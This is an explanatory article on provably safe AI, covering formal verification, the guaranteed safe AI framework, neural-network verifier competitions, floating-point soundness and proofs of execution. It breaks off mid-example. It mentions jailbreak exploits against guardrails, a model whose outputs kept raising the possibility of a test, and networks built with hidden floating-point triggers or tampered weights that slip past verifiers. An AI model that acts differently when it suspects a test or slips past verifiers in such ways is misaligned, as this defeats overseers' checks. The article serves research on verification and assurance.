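# Whether provably safe AI can be built on step-by-step formal guarantees about its computation

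## What is to be guaranteed: the computation, the output or the effect

Research on provably safe AI aims to show by mathematical proof, not just testing, that an AI system will stay within limits specified in advance. It uses formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a stated property for every input the property covers. Chip designers use formal verification routinely, and a few pieces of critical software have machine-checked proofs. The most ambitious proposals for advanced AI would attach a proof to every stage of what the system does, from the arithmetic inside the trained network to the consequences of its actions. Whether that can succeed depends heavily on what the proof is about, and people use "provably safe" for at least four different things.

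### What a test leaves open

Testing covers only the inputs that someone tries, which can be a tiny share of the possible ones. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra considered a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. In its working life, the circuit would perform almost none of the multiplications it had to get right, and nobody could know in advance which ones. Dijkstra concluded that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Showing that they are absent requires reasoning about the mechanism's internal structure.

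Unlike an AI model, a multiplier has a fixed job and nobody trying to trick it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) recall in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that specialists examined ChatGPT in detail for several months, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Attackers are still ahead of defenders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a competition that found over 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI products. Some models also now recognise tests, a difficulty Dijkstra never had to consider. When the evaluation firm Apollo Research examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's outputs mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo declined to treat its own results as reliable evidence of alignment.

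Tests are still useful. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver intervening, its failure rate on such roads is probably below one per million miles, or below three with 95 per cent confidence. But this estimate no longer applies when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may learn to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars, in which case the test would no longer represent current traffic. They offer bridge-building as an example of a better approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Engineers achieved this with calculations and safety margins, without formal proofs, so the comparison supports theory in general more than it supports verification.

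### A small program and its proof

Suppose a company that makes DNA to order keeps a sorted list of fragments from dangerous pathogens and looks up every order in it before printing the DNA. Binary search, the usual way to search a sorted list, checks the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the fragment, and repeats with the remaining half.

```
low = 1, high = length of list
while low ≤ high:
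    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if entry[mid] = x:   answer "present" and stop
    if entry[mid] < x:   low = mid + 1
    otherwise:           high = mid − 1
answer "absent"
```

The specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. Here it could be that, for every sorted list and every fragment x, the program stops and answers "present" if x is on the list and "absent" if it is not. Proving this doesn't require running the program. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and remains true after every step. In this program the invariant is that if x is on the list, it lies somewhere from position low to position high. At the start that range is the entire list, so the condition holds. If the middle entry comes before x in the ordering, so does every earlier entry, and the program can move low past the middle without excluding x.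 If the middle entry comes after x, the program can move high below the middle for the same reason. Each round shortens the range, so the loop must end. If it ends with an empty range, x is not on the list and "absent" is correct. The proof covers sorted lists of any length, including those nobody will ever test.

Checking those steps is quick and takes no imagination. Most of the work is finding the invariant in the first place, which *Loop invariants* (2012), a survey of the technique, calls "the key to every loop". Writing out the full proof is also tedious. Dijkstra did it for an even simpler loop and admitted that "the pomp and length of the above proof infuriate me as well".

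Much of the hope for provably safe AI rests on proofs being easier to check than to find. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) explains why. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the length allowed, while the time needed to check a given string grows only in proportion to its length. The checker for the proof language Metamath is 300 lines of Python. An enormous and inscrutable AI can therefore search for the proof without anyone having to trust it, provided it produces a proof certificate, which is a record that a small, simple program can check.

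A verifier is a procedure that establishes or checks that something meets its specification. It is sound if everything it passes meets the specification, given its assumptions, and complete if it can pass everything that meets the specification. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects every program is sound but useless, and one that passes every program is complete. For safety, a verifier must be sound, and we hope it is also complete enough to be useful. A theorem in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) implies that any fixed sound verifier of a very general kind will fail to certify some compliant cases.

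A proof also depends on its assumptions, as a famous bug in binary search shows. The programming teacher Jon Bentley published a version that he had proved correct and then tested. Bloch (2006), a Google engineer, reported in *Extra, Extra* that it was broken, along with nearly everyone else's. Microsoft's *Does your binary search work?* (2006) explains that the sum of low and high can exceed the largest whole number the machine supports. With ordinary 32-bit integers the limit is 2,147,483,647, so a list of a little over a billion entries can trigger the bug. The sum then typically wraps round to a negative number, and the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist.

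The proof given above has the same hole. Its logic is valid, but it assumes ordinary arithmetic for low + high, and on a real machine that sum can overflow. Computing low + (high − low)/2 instead fixes the program. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold for the running system: the checker, the specification, the compiler, the hardware and the assumptions. A specification can also be mathematically correct but describe the wrong goal. Engineers therefore distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?", in the gloss of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*) from validation ("did I build the right system?").

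### Four claims under one name

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives several meanings of "safe", including type safety in a programming language, freedom from hallucinations in generative AI and collision avoidance in an autonomous aircraft. "Provably" is also ambiguous, because the proof could cover the computation, the output or the effect. The difference can be seen in the DNA company example, where a customer's order has come back "absent" and the machine is about to print it.

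The company might prove that the approved program, and no other, ran on this order with this list and returned "absent". This guarantee about execution would be useful if an inspector suspected tampering with the software. But the approved program may be the one with Bloch's bug, in which case the screening is defective even though the record of it is accurate.

So the company repairs the bug and proves that the function the program computes gives the right answer for every sorted list up to a stated length. Later, an employee adds the fragments of a newly discovered pathogen at the bottom of the list instead of in their proper places. The theorem is still true, but it does not apply to the unsorted list, and the program may well answer "absent" for a fragment that is in it.

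A claim about the output concerns a single answer, in this case that the fragment in this order is not on the list. Anyone can check that by reading the whole list. Even if the claim is true, the customer could join the fragment to pieces from two other suppliers and make a working toxin that nobody who compiled the list had thought of. The output would then meet its specification but have an unacceptable effect.

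A guarantee about the computation can imply one about the output. If a function meets the full specification for every input in some range, and that function really ran on an input in that range, then the output also meets the specification and needs no separate check. A correct output, however, doesn't show that the program is correct. Someone who reads the list from end to end can confirm that this answer is right without knowing whether it came from a neural network, a person or a coin toss, but she learns nothing about the program and can't vouch for its later answers. Proofs about programs and outputs can't establish effects without a description of how outputs act on the world. The bigger the gap between what the specification says and the harm that worries people, the more the guarantee depends on that description.

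### From verified AI to guaranteed safe AI

The present programme developed from several earlier proposals, which did not all aim to prove the same one of these claims. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) took its example from seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's resources) with a machine-checked proof that it matches its specification. AI systems could run on such software, and the paper argued that engineers should also be able to verify the designs of the AI systems themselves, by building them from modules whose separate guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole. It acknowledged that the field had no formal "algebra" for defining and ranking such designs.

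*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) defines the goal of verified AI as AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness with respect to mathematically specified requirements. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. Most of the paper is about five challenges that make this difficult for AI: modelling the environment, writing the specification, modelling a system that learns, finding computational engines that scale, and designing systems to be correct from the start.

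Some systems operate in environments that are hard to describe formally. A device driver has a well-defined interface with the rest of the computer, but for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. When verification engineers don't know exactly how an environment behaves, they normally overapproximate it, using a description that includes every behaviour the real environment can show and possibly some that it cannot. In city traffic, this produces so many warnings about crashes that could not happen that the verifier's warnings become useless.

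Seshia and colleagues advised specifying the whole system rather than the learned component, because nobody can write down formally what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Later work followed this advice. "Keep at least this far from any object while moving" is easy to state and does not mention machine learning. In the terms used above, this replaces an exact claim about the perception network's function with a claim about what the car does on the road. The proof still needs assumptions, and Seshia and colleagues wanted a runtime monitor to check them while the car is driving.

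Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, a computer scientist, were much bolder. Their paper's subtitle describes their approach as the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They trace it to a 2013 paper by Omohundro and a 2018 talk by Tegmark. It relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, and on hardware that runs only such software. AI may write the program and the proof, but not the proof checker.

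That paper contains two proposals. In the first, even an inscrutable AI has to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. In the second, the powerful systems that people finally deploy will "generally not be neural networks", because the insides of a language model look far too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover the algorithms, and people or other AIs would translate these into ordinary code with proofs. Only the second proposal requires anyone to understand what the network has learned.

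Their argument that no other approach will work is weaker than the case for trying this one. It starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which establishes that a statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from them. They reason that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This is correct for a fully described finite machine, but the only proof might be an enumeration of states too long for anyone to write down. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a violation exists. The argument also doesn't help where the description of the machine's surroundings is incomplete.

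### The framework and its scale of verifiers

By 2024 these lines of work had come together in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", whose seventeen authors include Seshia, Tegmark, Omohundro, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The lead authors were Joar Skalse of Oxford and David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose own programme in this area later changed direction. The paper traces its basic architecture to Newell and Simon's problem-solving program of 1961 and does not claim it as new. Its contribution is a common definition, in which a guaranteed safe AI system is one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components.

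The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It should cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them. The specification describes which effects are acceptable and encodes the level of risk that society will tolerate, ideally decided through collective deliberation. That level could be stated as a number of accidents of a given size per year. The verifier provides the guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only the relation between inputs and outputs, while people usually care about the relation between inputs and outcomes. Their framework therefore aims at the last of the four claims, the one about effects.

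The examples in "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" differ enormously in how much the world model must cover. One is the translation of programs from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain classes of security hole, and the world model covers little more than the permitted inputs and the powers of an attacker. Another is an AI that proposes interventions to stabilise the climate, which would require a model of the climate. The paper grades world models and specifications on separate scales, and it anticipates the objection that the world may be too complex for the higher grades. It also grades verifiers, on a scale with eleven levels.

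| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates with randomly varied contents |
| 4 | Black-box fuzzing: a tool tries inputs, observes the responses and adapts its next attempts |
| 5 | White-box fuzzing: the tool also uses the system's internal states |
| 6 | Probabilistic inference that would cover every possible input if it ran for ever |
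| 7 | The same, combined with white-box fuzzing, so that the likeliest trouble spots come first |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero relative to the world model |
| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for humans to read, understand and check |

The authors require level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees. What developers ordinarily call evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) falls well below level 8. In a footnote, the authors concede that level 9 is sufficient where there is a formal proof, since humans need to understand only the few hundred lines of the checker.

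At the lower end of the accepted range, a guarantee may mean only that a search has covered 99 per cent of a system's states. That leaves the risk largely unknown if an adversary can choose among the rest. The definition is looser than the accepted range, because it also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation, which are at levels 6 and 7 of the scale. Even a level 10 proof holds only relative to the world model. A higher level makes the inference from model to verdict more trustworthy, but it does not make the model more accurate.

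In 2024, formal proofs of even fairly simple software properties took a great deal of specialised labour. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped to give this work to an AI that would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only mathematics and computer science, leaving it little opportunity to do harm. According to the Singapore document two years later, these techniques still could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems with current models and methods. The document described better prospects for proving particular properties of the code that AI writes, the software around a model and the measures that contain the model.

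The guaranteed safe AI framework is "agnostic" about how the core AI came to be. If the verifier and the world model together establish that the AI, or merely its output, satisfies the specification, the guarantee holds even if the AI remains uninterpretable. When only the output is verified, the verifier works as a gatekeeper, a trusted component that lets an output through only if it passes. Guaranteed safe AI therefore doesn't require a proof that follows the AI's own computation step by step, and showing that no such proof is possible for large neural networks would not refute the framework. This matters because participants in the science foundation's workshop thought that formal verification, as applied to AI, provides guarantees but has serious problems of scale and often cannot handle properties that concern meaning.

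Checking outputs instead of the computation creates new problems. A gatekeeper has to refuse any output it cannot verify, and some systems cannot safely stop when that happens. Switching off the controller of a moving car is dangerous, for example, so the proposal requires a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. The larger problem is that the guarantee now depends on the world model and the specification, which someone has to build and defend.

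Dalrymple and colleagues describe an alternative to their own approach, in which researchers extract an interpretable policy (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions) from the black box and prove safety guarantees about it directly, without a separate world model. They suspect this will often be harder. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well, and the axioms of Euclidean geometry fit on a page, while a program good at proving theorems from them does not. But chess and geometry have known rules. In settings as complicated as a hospital or a market, modelling the world could be the harder task, and Dalrymple and colleagues leave the comparison as an empirical question for each domain.

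## Proving bounds on a trained neural network layer by layer

The most direct way to guarantee what an AI computes would be to prove properties of the trained network itself. Once training ends, a network is a fixed calculation made of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, so we can prove things about it just as we can about binary search. But no programmer wrote it, and it has no invariant to explain why it works. Verification tools have to derive what it can and cannot do from its parameters, the numbers set in training. They can now do this for many networks with millions of parameters, as long as the property is narrow. Language models are much harder to verify, partly because of their size and partly because few of the properties people want from them have been written as formulas.

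### From a range of inputs to a range of outputs

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1.

```
h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

A ReLU is the function max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and units such as h1 and h2 are called neurons. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1. The network satisfies it because y is the distance between the two inputs, and two numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be more than 1 apart.

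The simplest verification method, interval propagation, tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. h2 has the same range. Adding the two intervals gives a range of 0 to 2 for y.

That range is sound, since it contains every output the network can produce, but it is too wide to prove the specification. y could reach 2 only if both neurons output 1 at the same time, which is impossible because h1 is positive only when x1 is larger and h2 only when x2 is larger. The intervals record each neuron's range but not how the two neurons are related. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes due to severe overapproximations", although they work well in practice. In a deeper network, the excess width from one layer carries into the next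 and tends to grow.

One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x1 is at least as large as x2, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x2 is larger, the same argument works with the neurons swapped. The two cases cover all inputs, so the specification holds.

Another remedy is to keep some of the relation between the neurons. The difference z = x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, and in that range max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so h1 is too. Likewise, h2 is at most (1 − z)/2. When we add these bounds, z cancels and y is at most 1, without any splitting. The leading tools also bound neurons by linear expressions instead of plain numbers, so that terms that come from the same inputs can cancel later.

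Linear bounds also lose information. If the network had computed h1 − h2 − z instead, its output would always be 0. But at z = 0 the linear bounds allow h1 to be 1/2 while h2 is 0, and the verifier can conclude only that the output lies between −1/2 and 1/2. To prove a tighter bound, it has to split the problem into cases.

Most strong verifiers therefore combine the two remedies in a procedure called branch and bound. The tool first computes a quick bound and stops if that proves the property. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, either by the sign of one neuron's input or by dividing the network's input range, and bounds each part again. Neurons whose input cannot change sign within the range need no split. The tool keeps splitting the parts it has not yet proved. Meanwhile it searches for an input that violates the property, since a single counterexample disproves it.

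### Why an exact answer can take so long

With n neurons whose inputs could be either positive or negative, there are up to 2^n combinations of signs, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 neurons. Good bounds let a tool discard huge numbers of combinations at once, but no method is likely to be fast on every network, because verifying ReLU networks exactly is NP-complete. Guy Katz and colleagues proved this in the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lists this complexity among the main disadvantages of exact methods.

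Verifying a network exactly can be hard because even small networks can encode hard logic puzzles. One standard puzzle, 3-SAT, asks for a way to set variables to 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that every clause in a list holds, such as "a or b or not c". For that clause, the neuron max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The network's inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, but further neurons can detect this by computing x − max(0, 2x − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all these quantities zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which computer scientists generally believe no algorithm can do.

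This limits the hope, described in the previous section, that an AI could find proofs that a small program then checks. A counterexample is always short, since it is a single input that anyone can run, but a proof that none exists may have to be long. Unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, some true properties of ReLU networks have no short proof in any proof system, so no AI, however capable, could find one. But this applies to the worst cases, and networks trained for useful tasks may well be easier.

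Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on 45 small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, which were certainly easier than the worst case. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and its five outputs score the possible turning instructions. Verifying one property took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. These networks are still a standard benchmark. In the field's 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 problems on them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

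### What the tools could verify in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. The winner was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool from a team led by the University of Illinois. It settled 3,164 problems, or 94 per cent, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

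| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
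| Image classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These are the winning tool's results on seven of the 24 benchmarks. The total of 94 per cent makes the field look somewhat better than it is, because tiny sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all the problems. Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, by far the largest network in the competition, although some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. It proved none for the much smaller traffic-sign networks.

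Most of the properties concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Others are closer to engineering requirements. For the drone, the verifier had to certify that the controller is stable within a given region. For networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, some specifications require the estimate to move in the right direction when a sensor reading changes. For networks that predict how to run a power grid, the verifier had to show that the predictions never violate physical limits by more than a set tolerance.

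A tool's verdict that a property holds is not yet a proof certificate, so relying on it means trusting the tool's entire code, which can be wrong. The competition's scoring rules give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, either for a wrong answer or for a missing or invalid counterexample. The winner received one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples in the networks. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply a checkable proof whenever they declare a property true.

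Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to bound than ordinary ReLU networks. A mechanism called attention sets weights that determine how much each position in the input draws on every other. The weights at each position always add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately ignores that constraint, much as interval propagation ignored the relation between h1 and h2. The network then multiplies these weights by other quantities that also depend on the input, which loosens the bounds further.

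The competition's two vision transformers had only two or three layers and classified about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. Verifiers had to prove that changing an image's pixels by up to 1/255 of the brightness range would not alter the answer. The benchmark's designers had removed the easiest cases and those where an attack succeeded. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 remaining properties within the limit of 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as proved, but the designers acknowledge that this benchmark may not expose an unsound verifier because so few false properties remain. ACT also incurred ten penalties elsewhere, so its perfect score is somewhat suspect.

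Several projects from 2026 try to tighten the analysis of transformers, including *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and *Vertex-Softmax*, which concerns softmax, the function that makes the attention weights add up to 1. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead approximates the network with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and numbers on its transitions. It proves that a network which reads its input one step at a time and keeps running totals can compute self-attention exactly, and it extracts the automaton from that network. A statistical test is then used to check whether the automaton is close enough to the original for conclusions about one to apply to the other. So far the formal guarantee covers only a restricted transformer architecture.

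The networks used to test these methods are still much smaller than current AI models. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues note in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that language models can have hundreds of billions of parameters. That is more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16, and more than a million times as many as the competition's small vision transformers.

### Shorter proofs from understanding the mechanism

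The competition tools treat all networks of the same design alike, without using knowledge of what a particular network has learned. Such knowledge made the proof about binary search short. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it could also shorten a proof about a neural network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside a trained network.

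They trained 151 one-layer transformers from different random starting points on a very simple task. Each network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of inputs. They aimed to prove a lower bound on that accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. This is more ambitious than proving robustness around one image, because it covers every input the network could receive.

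The researchers examined the networks' internals and found that each one puts more attention on larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies whatever it attends to. They used this mechanism to design 102 ways of proving the bound, which varied widely in length. They measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the proof.

| Type of proof | Operations (approximate) | Accuracy it guarantees |
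|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers and assume the worst of each group | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction for shared variables | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second type of proof relies on the network's structure. Gross and colleagues showed that if such a network is right on certain simpler sequences built from the numbers in an input, it must also be right on that input. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third type uses the full account of how the network works. Since the network barely attends to numbers well below the maximum, the proof can treat them together and assume that the most harmful one is present. This makes the proof another 16 times shorter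 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy to 70 per cent, even though the networks are almost perfect.

The difference between the last two rows comes from the same kind of mistake as in the two-neuron example. Suppose a proof needs the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z). Minimising f and g separately is quicker, but the two minima may occur at different values of y, while in the real network y has a single value. Gross and colleagues reduced the error by moving the part of g that depends mainly on y into the first term. They knew where to do this because they had seen which parts of the network hardly vary. The change doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

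The researchers could not shorten the parts of the proof that dealt with components they did not understand. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the simplified account more closely. This evidence comes from one toy task, and the researchers call some of the correlations only suggestive.

They also ran into a problem that could be much worse in large networks. The table of attention scores between numbers is the product of several matrices (grids of parameters), and a very simple approximation fits the product almost perfectly. To shorten the proof further, they approximated each matrix separately, again with small errors. But a proof has to allow for the worst way those errors could combine, so the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error and the guarantee became worthless.

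Worst-case error can grow very quickly with depth. If each of a hundred layers could enlarge an error by 10 per cent, a proof would have to allow for the error growing almost 14,000-fold. In the real network, errors mostly don't combine in the worst possible way, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't, in which case there may be no short proof either. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with heuristic estimates of what typically happens. Such estimates may be useful, but they would not be guarantees in the sense of formal verification.

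A later paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), presents the method as a way to grade explanations of a network. An explanation is good if it leads to a tight bound through a short proof. The paper also cites follow-up work on compact proofs by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Grading explanations this way could be valuable for interpretability research even if nobody ever proves anything important about a large model. To provide safety guarantees, the method still has to handle the ordinary components of a language model, since the networks in the 2024 experiments had no feed-forward layers or normalisation.

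### The objection from size and floating-point numbers

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that formal reasoning about the weights of AI models is hopeless. He likes formal verification in general and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests software against stated properties. But he said that even a small model with a few billion parameters is "wildly larger" than anything verification tools can usefully handle. He also considered the conclusions of many verifiers completely irrelevant because these tools reason about exact real numbers, while computers store the parameters as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision.

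To prove robustness in large networks, some researchers calculate a single number L, called a Lipschitz constant, instead of following ranges through the network. L limits how fast the gap between the winning answer and any rival can shrink as the input changes. If the gap at some input is larger than L × ε, no change smaller than ε can alter the answer. The check takes milliseconds, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that recent work applies it to models with billions of parameters.

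So some kinds of certificate are now possible for networks with a few billion parameters. However, one number for the whole network is a crude summary. On Murray's network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the method certifies 46 per cent of the test images as robust in exact arithmetic, and attacks show that at least 33 per cent are not robust. About a fifth remain undecided, even though the network was specially trained to be easier to certify. Hatfield-Dodds's objection still stands for richer properties of large models.

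His point about floating-point numbers is well founded too. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, because the format cannot hold 2^24 + 1, while double precision gives 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations, and parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks with hidden triggers. The ideal, real-number version of the network behaves well, but the deployed version detects the precision or the order of the additions and changes its answers. Every verifier they tested missed the triggers. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not have helped, since it would still be analysing the ideal network.

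Many of the best-known tools have this problem. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among those that assume real arithmetic, so strictly speaking, the competition's most impressive results apply to idealised networks. Ladner and colleagues check every reported counterexample by running the network in a fixed software environment, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

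How much this matters depends on whether someone is trying to exploit it. Murray examined a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness that assumes real arithmetic. For three normally trained image classifiers, his search found false certificates only for input changes far too small to be of practical interest, and none for changes of the usual size.

Murray then tampered with the weights of a network for handwritten digits, adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two steps almost cancel. In floating-point arithmetic, adding the large number rounds away the small digits that carry the signal, as in the sum above. The altered network was still 98.3 per cent accurate, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, he found a nearby image that the network classified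 differently. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false. A safety case that must allow for tampering therefore has to account for floating-point errors.

The best reply to Hatfield-Dodds is that one can also prove bounds on rounding error. Murray's certifier requires the gap between the leading answers to exceed L × ε plus an allowance for the largest possible rounding error. The theorem behind it is machine-checked, though the Python program that applies it is not. The certifier rejected every certificate that he knew to be false. On five of the six networks he tested, the allowance only slightly reduced the share of inputs certified. For handwritten digits, the share fell from 95.7 to 95.5 per cent. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46 to 19 per cent, but using measurements from a more precise run of the network raised it to 33.

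This answers the claim that floating-point arithmetic makes proofs irrelevant, at least for modest networks running at single precision on hardware that follows the standard rules. At half precision, with 16 bits per number, the method certified nothing. Large language models usually run at 16 bits or fewer, so this result does not yet cover the systems Hatfield-Dodds had in mind. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as another promising option.

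One can also translate the network into ordinary program code and verify the code, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight program verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its best configuration, the tool CBMC answered 375 correctly and 69 incorrectly. ESBMC made no mistakes in one configuration but settled only 162. These tools analyze something much closer to what the computer really does, but for now they give far fewer answers.

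### The missing specification

Even with faster tools and better arithmetic, we would still have to decide what to prove. A network is robust at an input x if it gives every input x′ within distance ε of x the same class as x. A verifier can work with this definition directly because it refers only to inputs, outputs and a distance. But robustness is a weak requirement, since a network that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust.

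Even for images, the mathematical distance is only a proxy for what people care about. *Science of Safe AI* notes that research on attacks usually limits the change to each image by a simple formula, whereas real cameras encounter rain, fog and objects that people have altered. It adds that properties that depend on meaning typically have no analytical form.

The competition's sentence classifiers show how researchers try to work around this problem for language. One is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer accurately. Nobody can write down every sentence with this meaning, so the designers generated variations of each sentence, some with a language model, and converted each one into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box that contained each group of variations. The specification requires the classifier to label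 every point in each box correctly.

A proof of that is a real result about the classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, but it does not cover the much larger model that turns sentences into numbers. A user may also phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and some points inside the box may correspond to no sentence. The theorem covers only whether the system recognises the question, not whether the chatbot then tells the truth.

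Specifying truthfulness in general would require a formal definition of when an arbitrary sentence is true. Honesty is even harder to specify because it depends on more than inputs and outputs. Suppose two chatbots give identical replies to every prompt, and both wrongly state that a certain medicine is harmless. The first learned the mistake in training, while the second contains the correct information and states the opposite. Only the second is dishonest, but any formula over inputs and outputs must have the same truth value for both. A specification of honesty would have to refer to what the network internally represents as true, and no one yet knows how to express that in terms of its parameters and activations.

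## Checking a single run: proofs of execution and formalised reasoning steps

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model behaves on every possible input. Checking a single run is more manageable because it involves only one prompt, one reply and one finite calculation. Cryptographic proofs can establish that a provider carried out that calculation, and they now work for a model with 400 billion parameters, but they do not show whether the reply is true or harmless. Other researchers take the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, translate it into formal logic one sentence at a time, and have a proof checker test each step. This comes closer to checking what the reply means, but the translation is unreliable, and the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer.

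### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n × n grids of numbers in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications of individual numbers. A client who hires someone else's computer to do this could check the result by repeating the multiplication, but that is the work the client hired the computer to avoid. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check in 1977.

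Suppose the server claims that C is the product AB. The client picks a random list r of n zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree, since A(Br) equals (AB)r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about n² steps, so the whole check takes about 3n². In this example, one entry of C is wrong:
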